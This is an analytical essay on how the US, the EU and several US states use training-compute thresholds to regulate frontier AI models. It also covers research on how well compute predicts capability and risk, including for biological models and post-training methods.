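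Others think the convenience of compute has misled regulators. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) call model size a "superficial, easy-to-obtain quantity" and a red herring, and make a similar complaint about FLOP. They argue that risk comes from combining a model with particular data, in training or in use, and a particular purpose, and that a model alone is not harmful. They compare two systems that pick out objects in images, which can be used to assess damage to buildings or choose military targets. The smaller, UniLSeg, has 170 million parameters and scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

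The comparison shows that a small specialised model can beat a large general one at the small model's own task. It doesn't show that data made the difference, because the two models also differ in design. It also doesn't provide a measure that a legislature could use instead. Gupta and colleagues themselves criticise existing policy documents for referring to "large" amounts of data without giving a number, and any number would have the same problems as token counts. Their point about data in use is stronger, and the "Deep Ignorance" results support it, since filtered models did well once they were given the right text.

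*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its model of AI progress, the advantage of very large systems shrinks over time, so people with little compute eventually have access to frontier capabilities. Restricting compute would then not be enough, and governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. But these would not become easier to control just because the need was greater. If the prediction is right, governments may have to rely more on narrow rules, such as limits on hazardous datasets, and less on general control of AI development.

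*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to govern training data, acknowledges that compute is physical and in some ways easier for a government to control. But it argues that stronger intervention would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Its example is a national research cloud, in which the state pays for computing, whereas requiring a few companies to report figures they already have would cost very little.

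The white paper grouped "assess" and "govern" together, but compute's advantage over data and talent is much clearer for assessing than for governing. The table compares the three inputs on both.

| | Compute | Data | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority see it? | Yes, at large scale | Mostly only what developers disclose | People, but not what they know |
| Can it count it? | Yes, in FLOP or chips | Tokens, but they vary greatly in value | Staff, but not skill |
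| Can it restrict or condition access? | Yes, through chip sales and cloud services | Private data yes, published data hardly | Partly, within the limits of civil liberties |
| Does it help to find frontier developers? | Yes | Little | Little |
| Does it help to change what they build? | Only by limiting scale | Yes, especially for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge | Indirectly, through staff who object or report problems |

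## Which laws use compute thresholds, and what do they require?

The European Union and the United States have both used training compute to trigger legal duties, but the duties are very different. Developers whose models passed the US federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations once had to send reports to the government. In the EU, the threshold is 10²⁵, and a developer that passes it must test the model and reduce its risks. California, New York and Illinois also use 10²⁶, but a developer's revenue determines most of its duties there.

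### A federal duty to report

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these mainly by capability, as large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.

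Nobody could apply that definition to a model before it existed, so the order added an interim test. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not specify which stages of training counted toward either threshold.

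Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected it from attack, and who held the finished model's parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require a licence or let officials block a release, so a company could release a model after reporting alarming test results.

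In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The same procedure would also apply to owners of very large computing clusters. The bureau expected the rule to affect about 15 companies at most.

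President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. Another federal rule, issued that same month, used the same threshold. It would have required licences to export the parameters of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule.

### The EU's two lines

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this is hard to judge, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines add an indicative test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is low; GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times as much. The test is only a guide, and a model that can only transcribe speech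 is not general-purpose even if its training compute was well above the threshold.

Every provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must keep technical documentation, including the model's training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also supply information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data described earlier. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information requirements.

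The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because the Commission expects developers to estimate compute before a large pre-training run, the notice can be due before the run begins.

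The provider may argue in its notice that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

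Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models no longer apply once a model is classed as posing systemic risk. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report test results, whereas the AI Act requires them to run the tests and act on the results.

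Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Very few companies that adapt a model will use that much.

These duties follow the same timetable as the training-data summary, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that neither the Act nor the American order sets a compute threshold for inference.

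### California's two attempts

California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered models that took both more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions. Before starting training, a developer would have needed, among other things, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely. The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required annual independent audits from 2026.

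Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest models. He then convened the working group that produced the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, and he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency.

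SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable general model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes compute used for later modifications. Because this is a definition and not a presumption, a developer has no right to contest the classification by arguing that its model is harmless. California also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

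Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to train one, is a "frontier developer". Before or at release, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, plus a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These requirements are unlikely to be difficult for a company that already publishes documentation with its models.

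The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and govern the use of those models inside the company (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (ZwillGen, 2025).

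"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that spreads misinformation or discriminates against job applicants would not normally meet this definition, however much compute was used to train it.

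SB 53 lets the developer decide in its framework which tests to run and how much risk is too much. The developer breaks the law if it fails to follow that framework. A company can therefore limit its obligations under the framework by promising little, though the framework is public and critics can compare it with those of competitors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer.

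*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. In its findings, the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to legislate again.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computing had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed to replace much of the text with language from California's law. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

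The amendment replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nonetheless goes further than SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how they approach it. RAISE exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

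New York also effectively requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the attorney general can seek the larger penalties for other violations.

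The filing goes to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. This office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act specifically lets it consider further reporting requirements, so developers could have to report more without a new statute.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act uses the same compute and revenue tests and 72-hour deadline, and has an annual version of New York's disclosure statement. Its main addition is an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require one.

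Under the Illinois law, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

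The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it has followed the statute and its own framework. The audit does not test the model's safety, so an auditor could find that a company had run every test it promised even if those tests were poor. Still, the audit gives outsiders a way to learn whether a company keeps its published promises. California and New York mostly leave that check to officials and whistleblowers.

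The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. In 2027, a large developer's transparency report is therefore supposed to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California's law will fill this gap for companies that operate in both states.

### From reports to audits

The table compares the instruments. For the three state laws in force or about to take effect, the second test determines only whether the heavier duties apply.

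| Instrument | Training compute | Second test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations | None in the interim rule | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal | Over 10²⁶ operations | None | Notify each quarter and answer questions | Never made final |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Type of output | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | In force |
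| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can rebut | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $100 million in computing cost | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, limits on release, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports; framework and risk summaries for large developers | In force |
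| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue | As in New York, plus annual audits of large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

The reporting duty in the UK white paper most resembles the one in Executive Order 14110. Both applied to models based on size alone and mainly required developers to give information to the government. The American order was more specific about what to report and also required test results. The Commerce proposal would have made the two more alike by turning the order's duty into regular reports from a handful of companies.

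Of the laws now in force, the EU's notification duty comes closest to a rule that only requires developers to report a model. It applies to a particular model and depends on compute, and officials can learn of the model while it is still being trained. But a company that sends the notice must also test the model and reduce its risks, as the EU has no category of model that developers must report without taking on further duties about its risks.

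The state laws require developers to publish transparency reports, usually when a model is released, but these reports need not include training compute. New York and Illinois will also collect filings from large developers, which identify companies and owners rather than training runs. Regulators in both states can decide what else a filing must contain, so they could ask for compute figures, but neither statute requires them to do so.

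### One company under four laws

A hypothetical company releases a general-purpose language model in 2027, sells it in the EU and operates in all three states. It trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and had $200 million in revenue the year before.

In the EU, the model's training compute is four times the threshold. The company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet the security requirement, as well as the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It could try to rebut the presumption. Its modest revenue does not exempt it, and the maximum fine is €15 million, because the Act's alternative limit, 3% of turnover, would be only $6 million. In the United States, the same model is at 40% of the threshold, so none of the three state laws applies, and Executive Order 14110 would not have applied either.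 Higher revenue alone would not bring the company under the state laws, because revenue matters only if a company is already a frontier developer.

If the company had instead used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the same revenue, it would be a frontier developer in all three states and would have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents. California and Illinois would also require it to follow their whistleblower protections. However, it wouldn't need a framework, a disclosure statement or an audit. The main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so officials would need some other legal route to fine this company for failing to publish its report.

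Few companies are likely to be in this position for long. At 40% utilisation, the larger training run would take about 140 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 per hour, it would cost $280 million, more than the company's annual revenue. The lighter requirements therefore mostly benefit start-ups that pay for training with investors' money before they have much revenue. A start-up controlled by a larger company does not benefit, because its affiliates' revenue also counts.

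If the company's revenue in the previous year was $600 million, it is also a large frontier developer. The duties in the last column of the table apply in addition to those in the middle column.

| Law | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $200 million | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $200 million | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All systemic-risk duties | No change | No change |
| California SB 53 | None | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days | Framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use |
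| New York RAISE Act | None | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Risk summaries, reports on internal use and disclosure statement; framework and audit from 2028 |

If the company first earned $600 million during 2027, it would not count as large under the revenue test until 1 January 2028. The Illinois audit duty would then begin 90 days later, on 31 March.

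In the EU, the fivefold increase in compute does not change the company's legal duties, because the Act has only one tier above 10²⁵. Those duties may still become harder to carry out, since a more capable model can have more risks to assess.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could replace much of this. The Trump administration and parts of the technology industry want a single national standard and have tried several ways to get one. They were first defeated in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for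 certain federal broadband money.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to cancel a state's law. The three frontier laws therefore remain law unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

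Federal pressure can still prevent new laws. Utah's HB 286 had the same 10²⁶ threshold and a $500 million revenue test. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and the administration that opposed it were both Republican.

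The main proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their draft in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. One clause would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

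The midterm elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Illinois could then probably keep its audits if the federal requirement were weaker, but someone would have to decide which of the two differently written requirements protects people more. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

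New York and Illinois have already partly planned for a federal law. Both let their regulators designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers can follow instead of the state's own. Illinois extends this to its whole act, but only if the federal rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own.

Commentators disagree about how much the states' differences burden developers. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a common model, because the three states share nearly all their definitions and thresholds. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers. A company can work out once whether it is covered and should be able to use most of one framework in every state, although it will have to meet different deadlines and file separately.

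At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This is a reasonable complaint about AI laws in general but a weak one about these three, since a small business is very unlikely to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, another panelist, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

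## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold assume that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Compute predicts capability fairly well when models differ in compute by a factor of a thousand, but poorly when they differ by a factor of ten. The link between capability and risk is harder to test, because risk depends heavily on who uses a model and for what.

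### From compute to capability

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute with the architecture formula and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their regression also accounted for each model's developer and release period, since better methods can raise scores without more compute.

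Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity about 14%, and the release period about 7%. The remaining 47% came from differences between individual models that the regression could not explain. Among 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

On average, ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That would raise a score of 50%, after correction for guessing, to about 69%. But the effect was weaker among large models, which matter most for a threshold. In the larger half of the major developers' models, the same increase would raise a score of 50% to only about 61%, compared with 75% in the smaller half. Part of this difference may come from bad data. Some of the largest models are closed, and random errors in their compute figures would make the effect look weaker than it is.

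Models also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute to match the performance of those at the 10th. That difference is larger than the tenfold gap between the EU's and California's thresholds, so a model just below either threshold could easily be more capable than one just above it. Larger differences in compute predict capability better. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which is usually enough to outweigh differences in efficiency.

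Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the first part of the period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues attributed the whole improvement to compute, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and would have scored higher if it had met them.

That result relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The estimate looks high, since the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ only in 2025. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would account for about 85% of the improvement in the same regression. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without models from the website that supplied this estimate, and compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

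Epoch AI found a similar trend on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, which gives 25%. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. But individual models were often far from the trend, as these examples from Epoch AI's data show:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
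|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
| GLM-4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 36% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP correctly covers Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the table. It also covers Mistral Large, GLM-4 and GPT-4, but not DeepSeek-V2 or Llama 3.1 70B, which both scored higher than those three. The compute figures are rough, so some of these classifications are uncertain. GPT-4's true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

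A single test can also misrepresent a model's general ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 179 models and 38 tests. The method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best match the actual scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. The calculation doesn't use training compute, so comparing the index with compute is not circular.

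According to Epoch AI, general capability is strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Since compute has grown over time, that correlation alone can't show how much of the improvement compute caused. A single measure of general capability can also hide specialised skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images.

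### The missing figures for closed models

All this evidence is weakest for the leading models of 2026. Most are closed, and their developers rarely publish training compute. Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added ten such models, training compute accounted for less of frontier progress but remained the largest factor.

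Epoch AI's chart has the same problem. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that the chart omits many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because it lacks compute estimates for them. According to one reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data is especially limited for recent closed models, and Epoch AI tests fewer small models.

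Researchers can test a closed model, but without knowing its training compute, they can't tell whether it fits the trend. The relationship between compute and capability may be as strong as ever at the frontier if the best models of 2026 used enormous amounts of compute, but it may have weakened if their developers relied more on better methods. The EU's AI Office is better placed to find out because it can ask providers for their compute figures.

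### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give good reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. People can misuse them for more harmful purposes, and more people will rely on them, so a failure can do more damage. But these models may also fail less often and be harder to trick, and Heim and Koessler write that nobody can yet say whether the higher stakes outweigh this greater reliability.

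Equally capable models can pose very different risks, depending on how they are used, released and safeguarded. A hospital might use one to recommend treatments, while a games company uses another to write dialogue. One developer might offer its model only to vetted customers through a monitored service, while another publishes the parameters for anyone to download and retrain. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) imagines two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one without safety training is much riskier.

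Risk also depends on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to cause harm, how capable they are, and how well society can withstand an attack. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. If defenders get better at using it, the risk can fall without any change to the model.

Training compute predicts capability imperfectly, and capability predicts risk imperfectly, so compute predicts risk even less well. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between compute and capability and 0.5 between capability and risk, and that compute affects risk only through capability. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so compute accounts for only 16% of the variation in risk. These numbers are invented, because catastrophic harm from AI is too rare for anyone to measure the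 real correlation.

Some harms do increase with scale. Hooker cites evidence that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare details from their training data, which can expose private information. But she points out that these problems appear in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Although they are a reason to worry about large models, they don't justify setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

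### Specialised biological models

Models built for biology are particularly hard to cover with a compute threshold. They learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than the whole internet, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about one-hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. A threshold high enough to exempt most general-purpose models would therefore also exempt almost all biological ones.

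Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold. A lower threshold makes sense if a given amount of compute produces more dangerous abilities in biology than in other fields, but it is unclear whether compute predicts danger within biology at all.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether training compute predicts capability and risk in biological models. For narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structure, there is little established evidence on how capability scales with compute, and data quality matters much more than it does for general models. They think a threshold could make more sense for broader models such as ESM3, which has many biological uses, but the evidence for those is also limited.

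By mid-2024 one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded the biological threshold of 10²³ operations by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, and suggested that the threshold might be too low. Many laboratories could afford a training run of that size, which costs about $140,000 at 40% utilisation and $2 per H100 chip-hour. Raising the threshold would spare more harmless research but also miss more of the models that the government wanted to know about.

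The word "primarily" created another problem because, as Hooker noted, a developer could keep biological sequences below half of its training data and so face only the general threshold of 10²⁶. She cited Galactica 120B and a version of Llama adapted for proteins as existing models that can work with biological sequences but were not trained mainly on them.

The data used to train a biological model may matter more than the amount of compute. A large model of plant proteins could exceed the biological threshold of 10²³ operations, while a much smaller model of human viruses stayed below it. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most about 1/4,000 of that threshold to restore the viral knowledge missing from their largest protein model.

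The biological threshold ended with the order. The EU's and California's thresholds apply only to general-purpose models, so a purely biological model could exceed them without being covered.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Hooker sees biological models as one example of a wider problem: the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She argues that this is because developers can improve a model with better data, a better design or further training that uses little compute. She concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

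Many of Hooker's examples compare model size rather than compute. She notes that Aya 23 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. According to Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as Llama 2 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters. The wide spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found is better evidence for Hooker's point, because they measured compute directly.

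She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws mainly predict average error rather than particular abilities, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. She acknowledges that some skills are more predictable, such as writing code, which has improved fairly steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a simple formula that links training compute directly to test accuracy, and reports that accuracy rises predictably. If so, developers can forecast their models' scores better than Hooker suggests. But a lawmaker choosing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ needs to know at what level of compute a particular danger begins, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and a formula for ordinary test scores doesn't show that.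 Hooker's complaint that neither the American nor the European threshold came with a scientific justification therefore remains strong.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk", but they think Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests and risk assessments, and a developer should be able to drop any early precautions that prove unnecessary. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

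Using a compute threshold as a first filter works well for harmless large models, since a closer look can clear them, but less well for dangerous small models, since those below the threshold don't get that closer look. Heim and Koessler accept that a filter will miss some risky models and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem.

How well a compute threshold works as a first filter also depends on whether regulators can make exceptions to it. The EU can exempt a harmless model above its threshold or add a dangerous one below it. California has no way to do either, so it relies on its threshold more than it should rely on a first filter.

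### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 centred on the problem of small models. Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

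Newsom warned that small models could become as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, but he named none that already were. Biological models make his warning plausible, though the bill would have done little about them. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill would also have covered versions of large models on which another company spent $10 million or more. It would not have covered a biological model that a laboratory trained from scratch for $1 million.

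The following month, the AI newsletter Transformer published a reply, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argues that thresholds are meant for dangers that no model yet poses but a more advanced one soon might, such as giving substantial help to an amateur trying to build a biological weapon. It also argues that new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first, because frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It recommends that governments test those models and restrict them only if the tests reveal a danger.

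Transformer also argues that if governments replaced the threshold with judging every model by its actual risk, they would have to require expensive tests on thousands of models that were very unlikely to be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests. The article acknowledges that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter misses, but says the cost would be too high.

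This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, where compute has tracked progress at the frontier. It is less persuasive for specialised models, because a biological model could be the first to develop a dangerous ability while being far smaller than the largest models. A government could address this without testing every model by keeping a high compute threshold for general models and separately requiring tests for models trained on especially hazardous biological data. Most start-ups would be unaffected.

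Newsom's warning about false security also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which leaves out smaller, specialised models too.

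## Which capable models can a training threshold miss?

A compute threshold can miss general-purpose models as well as small specialised ones, because a model can be more capable than its training total suggests. Some of its ability may come from computation that the total leaves out, or from a stage of training that achieves a lot with little compute. The methods that can have this effect include reinforcement learning after pre-training, distillation from a stronger model, fine-tuning of an existing model, and extra computation while a model is in use. Developers use them for ordinary reasons, mainly to make models better or cheaper to run.

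### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

OpenAI used to train each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

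A change in post-training explains this. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, while adding about a hundredth as much compute.

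Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

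The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but their thresholds can still miss a capable model trained this way because the total gives every operation the same weight. For a time, an operation used for reinforcement learning added far more capability than one used for pre-training.

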